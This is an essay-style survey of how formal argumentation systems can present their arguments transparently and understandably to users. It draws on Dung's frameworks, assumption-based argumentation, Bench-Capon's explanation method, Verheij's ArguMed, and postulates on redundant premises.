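# Transparency and understandability as design requirements for argumentation systems

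## Argumentation systems and the people who receive their arguments

An argumentation system is a computer program, or a formal model on which a program could be based, that reaches conclusions by building arguments and weighing them against counterarguments. Researchers in artificial intelligence have developed such systems since the 1980s, mainly to deal with incomplete or inconsistent information. Classical logic is poorly suited to both, because incomplete information often supports no useful conclusion and a contradiction implies every statement. People handle such information better. For example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety can fly, but withdraws the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Prakken's *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation* describes how researchers came to model this kind of reasoning as a competition between arguments.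 Lawyers, doctors and public officials reason this way in their work, and developers have built argumentation software for all three groups.

The person who receives an argument from an argumentation system has to decide whether to accept it. Designers generally expect this recipient to be able to follow the argument and, if necessary, challenge it. The meaning of that expectation depends on what the system has computed and how much of that it shows.

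### Arguments, attacks and verdicts

Toni (2014), in *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation*, starts with an example in which you are out walking with friends and one of them offers everybody a piece of lasagna. Argument A is that you should take some, because it looks delicious and eating it will make you happy. Argument B is that you should let the others have it, because you probably have no fork, your hands will be dirty, and you don't want to eat in those circumstances. B attacks A, and if there are no other arguments, B wins. But you might add argument C, that you shouldn't worry about the others and may have a fork after all. C attacks B and so defends A, which makes A and C the winning arguments. Toni remarks that the decision to take the lasagna is then justified dialectically, though possibly not ethically.

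Working out this verdict requires only a list of the arguments and a record of which attacks which, not any knowledge of forks. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) builds a general theory on that observation. It defines an argumentation framework as a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a relation between them. In the lasagna example, AR = {A, B, C} and attacks = {(B, A), (C, B)}. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set defends an argument if every attacker of that argument is attacked by a member of the set. Dung calls such an argument "acceptable with respect to" the set. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible, so someone could hold those arguments together and answer every objection to them in the framework.

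Three of the eight possible sets of lasagna arguments are admissible: the empty set, {C} and {A, C}. The set {A} fails because nothing in it attacks B, {B} fails because nothing in it attacks C, and every other set contains a conflict. Dung then defines several standards for choosing among admissible sets. The most cautious one starts with the arguments that nothing attacks (here C), adds the arguments they defend (here A), and repeats this step until there is nothing left to add. In the lasagna example, all the standards select {A, C}.

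Standards for accepting arguments do not always agree. *On the acceptability of arguments … 25 years later*, the foreword to a journal issue marking the 25th anniversary of Dung's paper, includes a dispute over therapy. One argument favours drug D1 because the guidelines prescribe it. Another favours D2 because a recent clinical trial found it more effective. Some experts argue that the trial had too little evidence behind it, while others argue that the evidence was sufficient. The two drug arguments attack each other, as do the two expert arguments, and the argument doubting the trial also attacks the argument for D2. A cautious standard accepts none of the four, because it has to start from an argument with no attackers and each of these has at least one. A bolder standard accepts any conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it, and three sets qualify: D1 with the trial in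 doubt, D1 with the trial sound, and D2 with the trial sound. A doctor who saw only the word "accepted" next to D1 would not know that D2 belongs to an equally consistent position, or that the choice depends partly on a disagreement about the trial's evidence.

### What an argument may contain

Dung deliberately left the internal structure of arguments unspecified so that the theory would fit arguments of every kind. Other formalisms specify it. Toni's tutorial uses one of them, assumption-based argumentation, which builds arguments from rules and assumptions. Toni formalizes the lasagna story with three rules: you are happy if you are eating and the food is good; the food is good (a fact, meaning a rule without conditions); and you are not eating if you have no fork and your hands are dirty. The assumptions, meaning the statements that somebody might dispute, are "eating", "no fork" and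 "dirty hands". Each has a contrary, and an argument for the contrary attacks every argument that relies on the assumption.

A program can use these pieces to build the argument for being happy. Its claim is "happy", and its support, the set of premises it rests on, is the single assumption "eating". The derivation is the series of proof steps that lead from the support to the claim. Toni draws it as a tree with "happy" at the root. The first rule connects "happy" to "eating" and "good food" below it. The "eating" branch ends there because "eating" is an assumption, while "good food" follows from the second rule, which has no conditions.

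The usual shorthand for this argument is {eating} ⊢ happy, which records the support and the claim but omits the rules. Toni explains that the rules do support the argument, but that writers leave them out because most procedures for computing winning sets don't use them once the argument exists. This shorthand can therefore be enough for the computation but still leave a reader wondering what eating has to do with happiness, or whether anyone has checked that the food is good.

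In the formal version, the conclusion is not to eat the lasagna. No rule leads to "fork", so no argument attacks the assumption "no fork", and the argument against eating wins. Argument C is missing from this version, and the verdict is reversed. This is not a mistake in the tutorial, since Toni presents these rules as only one way of encoding the story, but it shows how a sound calculation can give the wrong answer. A recipient who had a fork could easily correct the result if the assumption "no fork" were visible.

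Argumentation systems differ in how much of an argument they record. In the tradition that goes back to the philosopher John Pollock, as Prakken recounts, an argument is a graph of inferences from premises through intermediate conclusions to a final one. Another approach emerged around 1993, in which all inferences use a single deductive logic and an argument can consist of just its premises and conclusion. The choice affects which parts of an argument can be attacked. In Pollock's standard example, an object looks red, which is a reason to believe that it is red. Learning that a red light is shining on it undermines the inference from "looks red" to "is red", without disputing that the object looks red or giving a reason to think it is another colour. Assumption-based argumentation allows attacks only on assumptions, so a designer who wants to allow this objection has to add an assumption,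 for instance that the lighting is normal.

### Transparency, understandability and faithfulness

An argumentation system can show people the contents of an argument without their understanding it. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, treats showing and understanding separately in its principles for explainable AI: a system should supply evidence or reasons for its results, individual users should be able to understand its explanations, and the explanations should correctly reflect the process that generated the output. For argumentation systems, the corresponding properties are transparency, understandability and faithfulness. A system is transparent if people can inspect the premises, steps and conflicts behind a result. It is understandable if a given recipient can follow what it shows with the knowledge and time that person has, so the same display can be understandable to a logician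 but not to a juror. An explanation is faithful if it reports the reasoning that actually produced the result.

An explanation can be easy to follow but unfaithful. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), a paper on measuring the faithfulness of explanations that language models write, warns of post-hoc rationalisation, in which an explanation sounds plausible to people but doesn't capture what led to the prediction. Argumentation systems have an advantage here because they can show people the same arguments they used to compute the answer. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) makes this case for its method, ArgEval, which derives each prediction from a graph of arguments by a fixed calculation. The guarantee of faithfulness covers only the step from graph to prediction, not the source or quality of the arguments in the graph.

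Zeno, a web platform for public debate about matters such as town planning, was transparent without being understandable. The computer scientist Thomas Gordon (2009) looks back on the project in *Foundations of Argumentation Technology*, along with two decades of other work on software for legal and public decisions. Zeno's users were to enter issues, rival positions, arguments for and against each position, and constraints on the relative strength of the arguments. The program then calculated which positions had good support. Nothing in the calculation was hidden, since the users supplied what went into it. Yet the team never found a way for untrained citizens to enter or understand the constraints, and later versions dropped the calculation. Even the scheme of issues, positions and arguments was too hard for most of the public. The scheme worked best in small meetings where a trained facilitator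 typed everything in.

### Presentation as one of the system's tasks

Gordon counts presenting arguments clearly among the tasks that argumentation software should support. His model sorts these tasks into three layers with names from Greek philosophy. In the logical layer, the software constructs arguments by applying rules and common patterns of reasoning to a body of knowledge. In the dialectical layer, it compares and evaluates the parties' arguments, tracks what each party has committed to, and applies the rules of the proceedings. The rhetorical layer covers choosing which arguments to make and presenting them clearly and persuasively to the intended audience, perhaps with diagrams. It also covers the deciding authority's work, including composing a sufficient justification from the arguments put forward.

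Gordon does not insist on the exact borders between the layers, and they matter less than his inclusion of presentation as a task. Dung's theory covers evaluation, which is one task in the dialectical layer. A program that evaluates arguments perfectly but prints output its audience cannot follow therefore leaves one of the tasks on Gordon's list undone.

### Why recipients should understand

The plainest reason to require transparency and understandability is that an argument is supposed to convince someone. The anniversary foreword gives the example of small children, who keep asking "Why?" because they want reasons before they will accept a claim. A recipient who cannot follow the reasons is left with only the claim. Acceptance does not always depend on understanding, though, and the same foreword observes that a person may accept a supreme court's decision without believing it. Persuasiveness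 is also a poor guide to merit, since a slick explanation of a wrong answer may convince better than a clumsy explanation of a right one. A designer whose only purpose was to convince people could therefore do without faithfulness. Gordon's rhetorical layer supports effective advocacy as well as clear presentation, because it includes a private adviser that helps each participant further their own interests.

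Arguments can fail because a premise is false, and often the false premise is unstated. People leave out whatever they take to be common knowledge. For example, "Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is mortal" omits the premise that all men are mortal. Gordon regards such omissions as legitimate, since they save time and the other party can make a hidden premise explicit later. But the recipient can do this only if they can tell that something is missing. For his doctorate, Gordon designed the Pleadings Game, a program to model the opening stage of a civil lawsuit. It represented an argument as a set of statements, with no explicit link between premises and conclusion. Gordon later judged that this made missing premises harder to identify and decisions harder to explain.

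A recipient may also know a counterargument that the system lacks, as with the fork in the coat pocket. Gordon holds that no procedure can list every possible argument in realistic fields, because inventive people keep finding new readings of the law and new ways to describe the facts. A verdict therefore holds only relative to the arguments people have put forward, and a case that looks clear might have looked less so with a more creative lawyer on the other side. More computing power would not solve this problem, so somebody has to be able to add the missing argument. Recent work discusses this as contestability, and *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) holds that argumentation supports it naturally. People can contest an argumentative explanation if its reasoning is wrong, even when the output is correct. When a user contests part of ArgEval's mechanism over one case,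 its designers want the revised mechanism to perform better on other cases too.

Finally, the recipient may have to answer for the decision. Gordon raised this early on about legal expert systems, in which specialists write down the rules in advance. The lawyer who decides the case is responsible for the view of the law behind the decision, and the design must keep the specialists from "usurping the responsibility". People in that position seldom have training in logic, so Gordon wanted a system to explain itself "in terms users can appreciate". He recommended that the program's rules keep the structure of the legal texts, with general rules first and exceptions stated separately, so that a lawyer can check the program's reasoning against the statute. If a programmer recasts the statute in a tidier logical form, the conclusions may be the same, but they become hard to explain by reference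 to the statute.

Several cases test these reasons. Early systems that their makers rebuilt for users bear on whether reasoning that works for a program also works as an explanation. In 2010 Dung, Toni and Paolo Mancarella published design guidelines for practical argumentation systems, which raise the question of how to handle premises and steps that a claim does not need. Formal work on natural deduction, a style of proof in which every step applies a named rule, tests what a written-out derivation adds to a premise-claim pair. Proposals to restrict arguments to steps a reader can check address how difficult those steps may be. Experiments with formal proofs and verdicts measure whether people can follow them. The Dutch police system for online fraud reports tests the expectation in daily use. Studies of people who check AI-written reasoning test for false trust, the acceptance of a wrong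 answer because its explanation was convincing. A European court ruling bears on how much explanation a person can demand of an automated decision.

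## Early systems rebuilt so that users could follow them

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that applied rules collected from medical specialists to advise doctors on treating bacterial infections. If a user asked "how?" about a conclusion, MYCIN listed the rules and facts it had used. The answer was transparent and faithful because it came from the program's own record of its reasoning, but critics found such explanations unsatisfactory. In *The Long and Winding Road*, a review of his forty years' work on argumentation, the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon recalls that explanation had advanced little beyond MYCIN by 1990. In 1991, Bench-Capon, Lowes and McEnery described what was wrong with such explanations and how to improve them in *Argument-based explanation of logic programs*.

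A logic program is a set of rules and facts from which a computer proves conclusions. To establish S under the rule "S if P and Q and R", the program proves P, Q and R, often using further rules. The usual explanation repeats these steps until it reaches facts in the program's knowledge base or answers that the user typed in. Such explanations are easy to produce, because the program only has to record what it did, and they help programmers find faulty rules. But end users may not think of the subject as a chain of rules, and they don't need so much detail. They want the kind of explanation an expert would give.

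The paper's example is a rule that men over 70 are old unless they are Tibetan, since Tibetans are assumed to live exceptionally long. The program explains that John is old because he is a man, he is 80, 80 is greater than 70, and the program cannot show that he is Tibetan. The proof needs all of this, but most people would be satisfied to hear that John is 80, and most of the rest would want only the rule about men over 70. Nobody expects to hear about Tibet unless there is some reason to think that John comes from there.

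Bench-Capon and colleagues conclude that a proof differs from an argument. A proof cites premises from which the conclusion follows, and all its premises have the same status. An argument presents enough of the reasoning to convince its recipient, so whoever makes it has to choose what to include. They hold that outside mathematics and formal logic, people who ask for an explanation want an argument. They did not test this on users, and their case rests on how readers react to examples like John's.

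### How the 1991 method selects

A program can't choose between premises without information about what each one is for, and the rule itself doesn't contain that information. The rule about old men has four conditions, which logic programmers call literals. "Man" specifies the kind of thing the rule is about, since a dog is old at a much lower age. The next condition looks up John's age, the comparison with 70 is the actual test, and the condition about Tibetans handles a rare exception. These differences don't affect what the program can prove, so a programmer who cares only about correct conclusions has no reason to write them down.

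Bench-Capon and McEnery had earlier attached a ready-made explanation to every rule. This worked, but somebody had to write each explanation. In the 1991 method, the programmer adds only one word per condition, a label that gives its role. The roles come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 scheme, in which data support a claim, a warrant is the general rule that justifies the step from data to claim, and a rebuttal is an exceptional condition under which the argument fails. Bench-Capon and colleagues added a "context" for the kind of thing under discussion. They left out Toulmin's "backing", the support for the warrant, because they found nothing in a logic program that corresponds to it.

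| Condition in the rule | Label | Role in the argument | Where it appears in the text version |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is a man | class | Context | On request |
| X's age is A | data | Data | First sentence |
| A is greater than 70 | cond | Part of the warrant | Second sentence |
| X is not Tibetan | qual | Rebuttal | Third sentence |

A metainterpreter, a program that runs another program and can record how it reaches its results, does the sorting. Given the claim that John is old, it works backwards through the rules to the facts, then uses the labels to arrange what it found. Suppose another rule makes any male human a man. The metainterpreter then produces two linked arguments. The first is for "John is old", with his age as data and "John is a man" as context. That context points to the second argument, which is for "John is a man" and has "John is male" as data and "John is human" as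 context. If the metainterpreter needs a claim it has already established, it refers to the existing argument instead of proving the claim again.

The result is independent of any format, so a designer can present it in several ways. One is a diagram, for people who know the scheme and don't mind logical notation. Another is a short paragraph. Templates turn the stored relations into simple sentences, Toulmin's scheme determines their order, and a last step adds pronouns. The paragraph opens with "John is old because his age is 80." It then gives the warrant, that he is old if his age is greater than 70, and ends by dismissing the exception. A designer could show only the opening sentence until the user asks for more. A user who asks for the context learns that John is a man and that a man is old if he is over 70, and can then ask why John counts as a man.

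### From reading an explanation to questioning it

Bench-Capon later made these requests central. In his retrospective account, the move from proof to argument made the user a participant rather than a passive consumer of proofs, and this required a dialogue. The first dialogues he and his colleagues designed followed natural deduction proofs and were "rather stilted", while later ones based on Toulmin's scheme were more natural. In a later version, users moved around the linked arguments with a fixed set of questions. Asking "why?" brought up the data, and "presupposing?" brought up the kind of thing under discussion. Two people with different background knowledge could therefore reach the same conclusion by different routes, whereas a list of rules and facts is the same for everyone.

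Bench-Capon's idea of the user's job came partly from his time as a trainee policy maker in the British civil service, where he saw officials prepare arguments for and against each proposal and leave the choice to the minister. Logic programs can derive both a statement and its contrary. Bench-Capon valued this ability, which looks like a defect in a program meant to prove things, because it let the program supply the arguments on both sides and leave users to decide what to believe. On this view, the arguments are the system's main product.

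He also points out that an expert system justifies its conclusions by its rules, but only the quality and authority of the expert justify the rules. The 1991 scheme doesn't justify its rules either, because it leaves out backing. For example, John's questioner can find out that men over 70 are old, but not why the limit is 70.

### From Argue! to ArguMed

Bart Verheij, who worked at the law faculty in Maastricht, built programs in which users could argue about the rules as well. He called them argument assistants. The user enters the arguments, and the program keeps track of them and works out which statements are justified. *Argue!* (Verheij, 1998) introduced the earliest of them, which had a screen for drawing arguments.

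*Argument Mediation For Lawyers* (1998) uses a Dutch dispute between a cab driver and a municipality to show how users drew arguments in Argue!. Under Dutch law, a court first decides whether someone has a general duty to compensate for damage, and then what share of it they must pay. The municipality had the duty, but the court attributed all of the damage to the driver, so the municipality owed nothing. The user typed statements into boxes and connected reasons to conclusions with arrows. To show that the driver's responsibility blocked the step from a general duty to full payment, the user had to draw a "defeater", a pair of connected rectangles, one around the attacking statement and the other around whatever it attacked.

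The user then clicked "Evaluate", and the program calculated one round at a time, turning justified boxes white and crossing out defeated ones, while undecided boxes stayed grey. Another button, "Jump", treated statements as justified unless something attacked them. If two statements attacked each other, repeated clicks could make both alternate between justified and unjustified. This was useful to a researcher studying circular attacks, but it would have confused a lawyer drafting a pleading.

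Verheij writes in *Automated Argument Assistance for Lawyers* that Argue! was replaced because its graphical interface was too unfamiliar for the intended users and its underlying theory was not transparent enough. The same cab driver's case already looked simpler in an experimental system with templates, which are forms for entering one move at a time. To enter the driver's responsibility, the user clicked "Exception", typed the exception and selected the reason and conclusion whose connection it blocked. ArguMed, the successor to Argue!, also used templates.

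The diagram in the first ArguMed showed that an argument was defeated, but not which argument had defeated it. Users also could not question whether one statement was a reason for another. Version 2.0, from 1999, added attacks to the diagram and introduced warrants, such as the rule that if Peter has violated a property right, then he has committed a tort (a civil wrong). A user could support this warrant by citing an article of the Dutch civil code, or dispute it by citing legal writers who hold that violating a property right is not in itself a tort. This filled the gap left by the 1991 scheme.

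Verheij describes an argument with all its warrants written out as the counterpart of a proof in classical logic. But ArguMed left warrants out unless the user ticked a box, because he found it convenient in practice to state only those that somebody wanted to argue about. Bench-Capon and colleagues had started with complete proofs and looked for ways to shorten them, but their default was also an argument that omits what nobody disputes.

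### What Verheij's users could and could not do

Ten people, mostly students and staff of the Maastricht law faculty, tried out version 2.0. Verheij (2003), in *Artificial argument assistants for defeasible argumentation*, wanted to know how far people could understand the system without instruction, so the test explained little at first. Participants saw examples without comment and were asked to reproduce pieces of argument in the program. Some finished almost without a mistake, and most enjoyed the test. They understood arguments with reasons and exceptions reasonably well as long as there were no warrants. Warrants were hard to enter, and not everyone saw what they were for. Some participants had trouble distinguishing issues from assumptions, and some could not connect the slots in a template with what was happening in the diagram. Several expected to be able to click on the diagram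 itself, for instance to correct a typing error, but couldn't.

Ten people are too few to show how common these difficulties are, but the results led Verheij to drop the templates in the next version, from 2001. Users double-clicked on the screen to type a statement, and right-clicked on a statement or an arrow to support or attack it. Arrows now counted as statements too, so a warrant became a reason for an arrow, and an exception became an attack on one. Verheij (2005) reports in *Virtual Arguments* that a second user evaluation confirmed that the new interface was natural and easy to use.

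The change also let users express objections that Argue! could not represent. In Verheij's example, a pub fight leaves someone with several broken ribs, with complications. The accused denies taking part, but ten witnesses contradict him. In Argue!, a user could enter the denial as an attack on the claim that he had inflicted grievous bodily harm, but could not enter the witnesses' evidence against it. Nobody disputes that he gave this testimony, only that it defeats the claim, and Argue! did not allow attacks on attacks. Nor could the user cite the article of the criminal code under which grievous bodily harm carries up to eight years in prison. The last version of ArguMed allowed both. Adding the witnesses changed the claim's status from defeated to undecided, because an earlier case had treated several broken ribs as ordinary bodily harm. A more specific precedent, about broken ribs with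 complications, then decided the claim against the accused.

### What a summary hides and what it reveals

Verheij's slide *Argument forms* compares ways of writing an argument down. He notes that premise-claim pairs are useful as summaries of arguments with more structure, but do not show the "support path" from the premises to the claim. In Peter's case, the full argument is that he has violated a property right, so he has committed a tort, so he must pay for the damage. The premise-claim pair leaves out the tort and says only that he has violated a property right, so he must pay. Verheij explains that under Dutch law, if Peter was not to blame, his act can still be a tort, but his duty to pay may be affected. A reader who sees the full path can tell that this objection applies to the step from tort to payment, while a reader with only the pair can object to the result but cannot identify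 which step fails.

Bench-Capon gives an example that suggests the opposite. Suppose we hear that people in Liverpool are mostly poor, except in the small district of Woolton, where many of the football club's players live. A programmer might write one rule that anyone who lives in Woolton lives in Liverpool, and another that people who live in Liverpool are, as a rule, poor. Each rule looks harmless, especially in symbols, but together they produce an argument that the footballer Pepe Reina is poor because he lives in Woolton, which is the opposite of what we heard. The mistake is obvious in this short argument but easy to miss in the steps behind it. To correct it, the programmer has to return to those steps and add an exception for Woolton to the rule about Liverpool. A reader may therefore notice an error sooner in a summary but need the derivation to find its source.

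*Argumentation support software* (Verheij, 2007) describes a law course for about 400 students a year that gave Verheij further reason to doubt that people learn best from explicit structure. At first, students had to record systematically how the legal rules, their conditions and the facts of a case fitted together. They found this tedious, and good examples of written solutions were much easier to follow. Results improved when teachers trained students on written solutions, although the grading points exactly matched the elements of the earlier records. Students seldom made logical errors and struggled mostly with the law, such as which rules applied and which facts satisfied a condition. Verheij notes that these lessons come from teaching experience, not formal experiments, and that there was still only limited evidence that diagram software was effective.

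### Many arguments or one in detail

By 2010 there were enough argument assistants for researchers to look for general lessons. In *Developing Argument Assistant Systems from a Usability Viewpoint*, González, Chesñevar and colleagues drew 31 guidelines, in eight categories, from the features these tools had in common and from established principles of usability. Designers should leave out irrelevant information and unnecessary options, use the language of the user's field, and provide simple ways to express a conflict between arguments. Users should be able to see an overview of a whole debate and zoom in on part of it without losing track of the situation. Under another guideline, non-experts who have used a tool should be able to state the criteria by which it prefers one argument to another. Zeno would not have met this guideline, because its users never understood its constraints on the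 strength of arguments.

One guideline is that a tool should match both its underlying theory and the real world, but these aims can conflict. The defeaters in Argue! followed its theory closely, which is partly why lawyers would have found them strange. The guidelines also don't specify how much of an argument's derivation to show. González and colleagues call them a first attempt that needs testing with users, since some may make no real difference and others may not hold in every field.

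*Socratrees* (Jeuris, 2018) describes a website for public debate that aims to give an easily digestible overview of all the arguments about a statement rather than present any one of them in detail. Each page shows a single statement of at most 120 characters, with supporting and opposing statements side by side. Clicking on one of these opens a similar page about it. The site does not calculate a verdict, so it has no result to explain, and readers draw their own conclusions.

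Over six weeks, 18 users other than Jeuris posted 128 statements. Fourteen people, none of whom claimed to be familiar with argumentation theory, answered a survey at the end. Eleven commented that dividing statements into supporting and opposing ones gave a quick or convenient overview that made arguments easier to understand. These comments are encouraging, but the survey collected opinions about the site's potential and did not test whether anyone had understood a particular argument. Jeuris also moderated throughout and posted almost twice as many statements as everyone else combined.

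Users found the part of Socratrees closest to a warrant confusing. They could click on the stalk joining two statements to argue about whether one was relevant to the other. For example, "All questions seek knowledge" supports "There are no stupid questions", and it is relevant because seeking knowledge cannot be stupid. But a user could just as well give "Seeking knowledge cannot be stupid" as the reason, and "All questions seek knowledge" as what makes it relevant. To discuss relevance, users had to keep three statements and two relations in mind. Jeuris still considers the feature essential.

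Verheij's law students and staff had trouble at the same point almost twenty years earlier. In both studies, however, people were entering their own arguments, and a warrant may be easier to read than to write. Later experiments with readers provide more direct evidence on this.

### What the 1991 method leaves out

A system can present an argument instead of a proof without discarding the intermediate steps. In the method of Bench-Capon and colleagues, the metainterpreter has to complete the proof before it can present an argument, and users can ask for most of the steps it initially leaves out. Only the arithmetic, such as 80 > 70, is never shown, and anyone who knows John's age and the rule can work it out. Bench-Capon and colleagues object to listing the steps without selecting among them.

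The paper's larger example shows how much depends on the selection. Under the nationality law of a fictional Eden, a male is a citizen if his father is a citizen and he is over 16, unless he is a murderer or has been exiled. A conventional trace for the 23-year-old Abel would contain seven items: Abel is male, a certain man is his father, that man is a citizen, Abel is 23, 23 is greater than 16, the program cannot show that Abel is a murderer, and it cannot show that he is an exile. The argument version needs three sentences: Abel is a citizen because his father is one and he is 23; the rule requires a citizen father and an age over 16; and Abel is neither a murderer nor an exile. The paper calls this an excellent explanation and invites doubters to write out the trace and compare.

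The argument is easier to read, but it omits the condition "male" because the programmer labelled it as context. The rule as stated therefore seems to cover daughters as well as sons. A woman in Eden might well find that condition the most objectionable part of the law, yet she would learn of it only if she asked for the context. The programmer has to guess what recipients take for granted when choosing the labels, before knowing who the recipients are.

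The retelling also changes the exceptions. It states that Abel is not a murderer, when the program only failed to show that he is one. Inferring the first from the second is safe only if the program's records would include any murder he had committed. Bench-Capon later wrote that some systems made this assumption where it was inappropriate. The trace is clumsier, but an official who read in it that the program was "unable to show" a murder would have had a reason to check the records.

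## The 2010 design guidelines and the problem of redundant arguments

Dung, Toni and Mancarella's 2010 guidelines concern the arguments in systems that support practical reasoning, whereas the usability guidelines of González and colleagues concern the tools that people argue with. The three researchers state the features they want as postulates, which a formal model either satisfies or violates, and use them to examine two existing approaches, assumption-based argumentation and argumentation in classical logic. In *Classical Logic, Argument and Dialectic*, D'Agostino and Modgil (2018) restate three of the postulates and use them to assess their own system.

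The transparency postulate limits the time needed to check a submitted argument. The time to verify that the argument is legitimate may grow at most polynomially with its size, so doubling the length might multiply the work by four or eight, but adding a single premise would not double it. Verifying that the argument attacks another may take time at most proportional to the length of its conclusion. The relevance postulate requires the support to bear on the claim, at least in the weak sense that the argument proves its claim "without any obvious redundancy of any parts of the support". The no-dismissal postulate says that a system must not leave out a legitimate argument without a reason, and that any omission must leave the verdicts on the remaining arguments unchanged.

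"Transparency" in this postulate concerns only how much computation it takes to inspect the premises, steps and conflicts behind a result, which is narrower than the usual sense of letting people inspect them. D'Agostino and Modgil take the postulate to guarantee that any party, however unsophisticated, can understand the arguments. That seems too strong, because a polynomial limit describes how a computer's work grows with the size of its input. A proof with ten thousand easy steps stays within the limit but is too long for a juror to finish reading.

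### An irrelevant premise in the lasagna example

Toni's lasagna story contains a small case of the redundancy that the relevance postulate forbids. In *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation*, Toni abbreviates the sentences of the formal version to letters and writes its three rules with an arrow that means "if":

- p ← q, a (you are happy if the food is good and you are eating)
- q ← (the food is good)
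- r ← b, c (you are not eating if you have no fork and your hands are dirty)

The assumptions are a, b and c. Their contraries are r ("not eating"), s ("fork") and t ("clean hands").

In Toni's trees, only the conditions of the rule that concludes a sentence may appear directly below it. The assumption b cannot appear in the tree for p, because no rule used in that tree has b as a condition. The tree's support is therefore {a}, and Toni counts {a} ⊢ p as an argument but not {a, b} ⊢ p.

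A program can also build arguments forwards, as a list in which each sentence is an assumption or follows by a rule from earlier sentences. The list "a, q, p" corresponds to the tree. But "a, b, q, p" also satisfies the definition, because later lines don't have to use b. The result is {a, b} ⊢ p, the redundant argument that you will be happy because you are eating and have no fork.

Now suppose you find a fork in your coat and add the fact s to the rules. Until then, the argument from no fork and dirty hands defeated {a} ⊢ p. The new fact defeats that argument because it contradicts b. Nothing can attack the fact itself, because it rests on no assumptions, so {a} ⊢ p is now accepted. The padded argument is rejected because the fact contradicts one of its premises too. Finding a fork therefore removes the only objection to eating the lasagna but also defeats an argument for eating it.

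The padding does not affect which claims the system accepts. As Toni explains, every forward argument has a counterpart in tree form with the same claim and the same or a smaller support, so p is accepted under either definition. But the output may still mislead readers. If the program displays the padded argument as "rejected" and gives the fork as the reason, a reader could easily conclude that the fork counts against eating.

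The 2010 guidelines use redundancy to make the postulates precise. In D'Agostino and Modgil's restatement, an argument Y is redundant if some argument X attacks everything Y attacks and is attacked only by arguments that also attack Y. The padded argument is redundant in this sense, with {a} ⊢ p as X. The two have the same claim, so they attack the same arguments. The argument from no fork and dirty hands attacks both, while the fork attacks only the padded one. A system can delete all redundant arguments without changing the status of the others, which satisfies the no-dismissal postulate.

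This test, as restated, compares arguments only by their attacks, not by their claims. In Toni's original example, the argument for being happy attacks nothing, because "happy" is not the contrary of any assumption. The argument that the food is good also attacks nothing, and nothing attacks it. Taken literally, the test therefore makes the argument for being happy redundant, and a system could delete it without affecting any other verdict. That may be a sensible way to save computation, but for a user who wanted to know about happiness, the designer would have to compare only arguments with the same claim.

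### Minimal support in classical logic

Classical logic has a stricter way to prevent redundant premises. Under the definition that D'Agostino and Modgil give as standard, a pair (Δ, φ) is an argument if the premises Δ entail the claim φ, Δ is consistent, and no proper subset of Δ entails φ. The last condition, subset minimality, excludes any premise that is not needed to entail φ.

A program can test for redundant premises by removing each one in turn and checking whether the claim still follows. Twenty premises need only twenty tests, because a claim that does not follow after one premise is removed will not follow after more are removed. But each test can be slow. A truth table for 30 basic statements has more than a billion rows. Other methods are usually faster, but under a widely accepted conjecture in complexity theory, none is fast in every case. In first-order logic, which adds "all"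 and "some", no procedure can determine in every case whether a claim follows. Checking consistency raises the same difficulty. D'Agostino and Modgil acknowledge that algorithms for formulas of a restricted form have given encouraging results in tests.

Checking a written-out proof takes much less computation, because a program only has to compare each step with the rule it cites. Classical arguments with minimality and consistency checks therefore violate the first half of the transparency postulate. They also have trouble with the second half. In the two forms of attack that earlier research found to behave well, the attacker's claim must either entail the negation of a premise or be logically equivalent to that negation. According to D'Agostino and Modgil, neither form meets the guidelines' limit on the computation needed to check an attack.

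D'Agostino and Modgil call subset minimality "blunt and prohibitively expensive", and point out that people don't check each other's premises for it. They propose excluding only premises that share no vocabulary with the claim or the other premises. Suitable restrictions on the proof rules can do this without a separate test. This would keep "Paris is in France" out of an argument that Tweety can fly, but not necessarily "Tweety is yellow", which is just as useless but mentions Tweety. They know of no proof system that produces only subset-minimal arguments.

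### Premises that an argument uses but does not need

Assumption-based argumentation requires neither minimality nor consistency. Toni leaves out consistency partly because checking it takes a lot of computation, and the tree structure is meant to ensure relevance instead. A program can check a tree quickly by comparing each sentence and the ones below it with a rule. But the tree guarantees only that the argument uses every premise, and some of those premises may be unnecessary.

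Li, Cohen and Parsons (2017), in *Two forms of minimality in aspic+*, construct such arguments in ASPIC+, a general framework that builds trees from premises and from rules with or without exceptions. They start with the premises p, q and r and three rules: p and q give s, s gives q, and q and r give t. The letters have no fixed meaning, but suppose a detective reads them as follows:

- p: the shop's log is accurate.
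- q: the shop was closed on Monday.
- s: the log shows that the shop was closed on Monday.
- r: the suspect says he was shopping there on Monday.
- t: the suspect's alibi is false.

The direct argument infers that the alibi is false (t) from the shop being closed (q) and the suspect's statement that he was in it (r). A longer argument infers from q and p that the log shows the shop as closed, then infers q from the log, and finally infers t. It is circular because it uses q to derive q, but ASPIC+ accepts it because each premise is a condition of some rule in the tree. If the suspect's lawyer shows that the log is full of mistakes, the longer argument loses a premise while the direct one is unaffected. The fork problem therefore also arises in a system whose definition excludes unused premises.

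Some detours add no premises. In another example from Li and colleagues, p and q together give r, r gives s, s gives t, and t gives r again. An argument for r can stop when it first reaches r, or continue through s and t and derive r a second time. Both versions rest on p and q, so they look identical in a system that records only the premises and the claim. Redundancy can also occur without a circle. If p and q are separate reasons for r, an argument that uses r twice may derive it once from p and once from q, although either reason would be enough for both.

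Li and colleagues show that designers can exclude all of these redundant arguments in ASPIC+ by adopting a stricter definition, under which no smaller selection of an argument's own premises and rules may reach the same claim. The definition is also compatible with assumption-based argumentation, which defines arguments in the same way. If the rules contain no variables, a program can check this efficiently by removing each premise and rule in turn and testing whether the rest still reach the claim. This is much easier than deciding what follows in classical logic. Another solution, developed for assumption-based argumentation, replaces the trees with graphs in which each sentence appears only once.

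All these definitions take the rules as given, so they cannot detect unnecessary conditions inside a rule. ASPIC+ can represent classical logic by treating every valid inference as a separate rule. One such rule leads from "Tweety is a bird" and "it is raining" to "Tweety is a bird or a bat". The tree uses both premises, and the argument also passes the stricter test, because removing either premise would break its only rule. A programmer who writes an unnecessary condition into a rule about benefits or tax creates the same problem. The system will then reject the argument whenever that condition fails, and the argument's structure will not show that the condition was unnecessary.

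### Letting attacks deal with faulty arguments

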